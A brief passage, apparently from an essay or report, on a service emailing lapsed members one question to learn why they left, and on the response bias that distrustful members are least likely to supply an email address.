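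To learn why people leave, the service could ask new members for permission to email them one question if they stop visiting for a month. Many would refuse or never answer, and those who most distrusted the operator would be the least likely to give it an email address.
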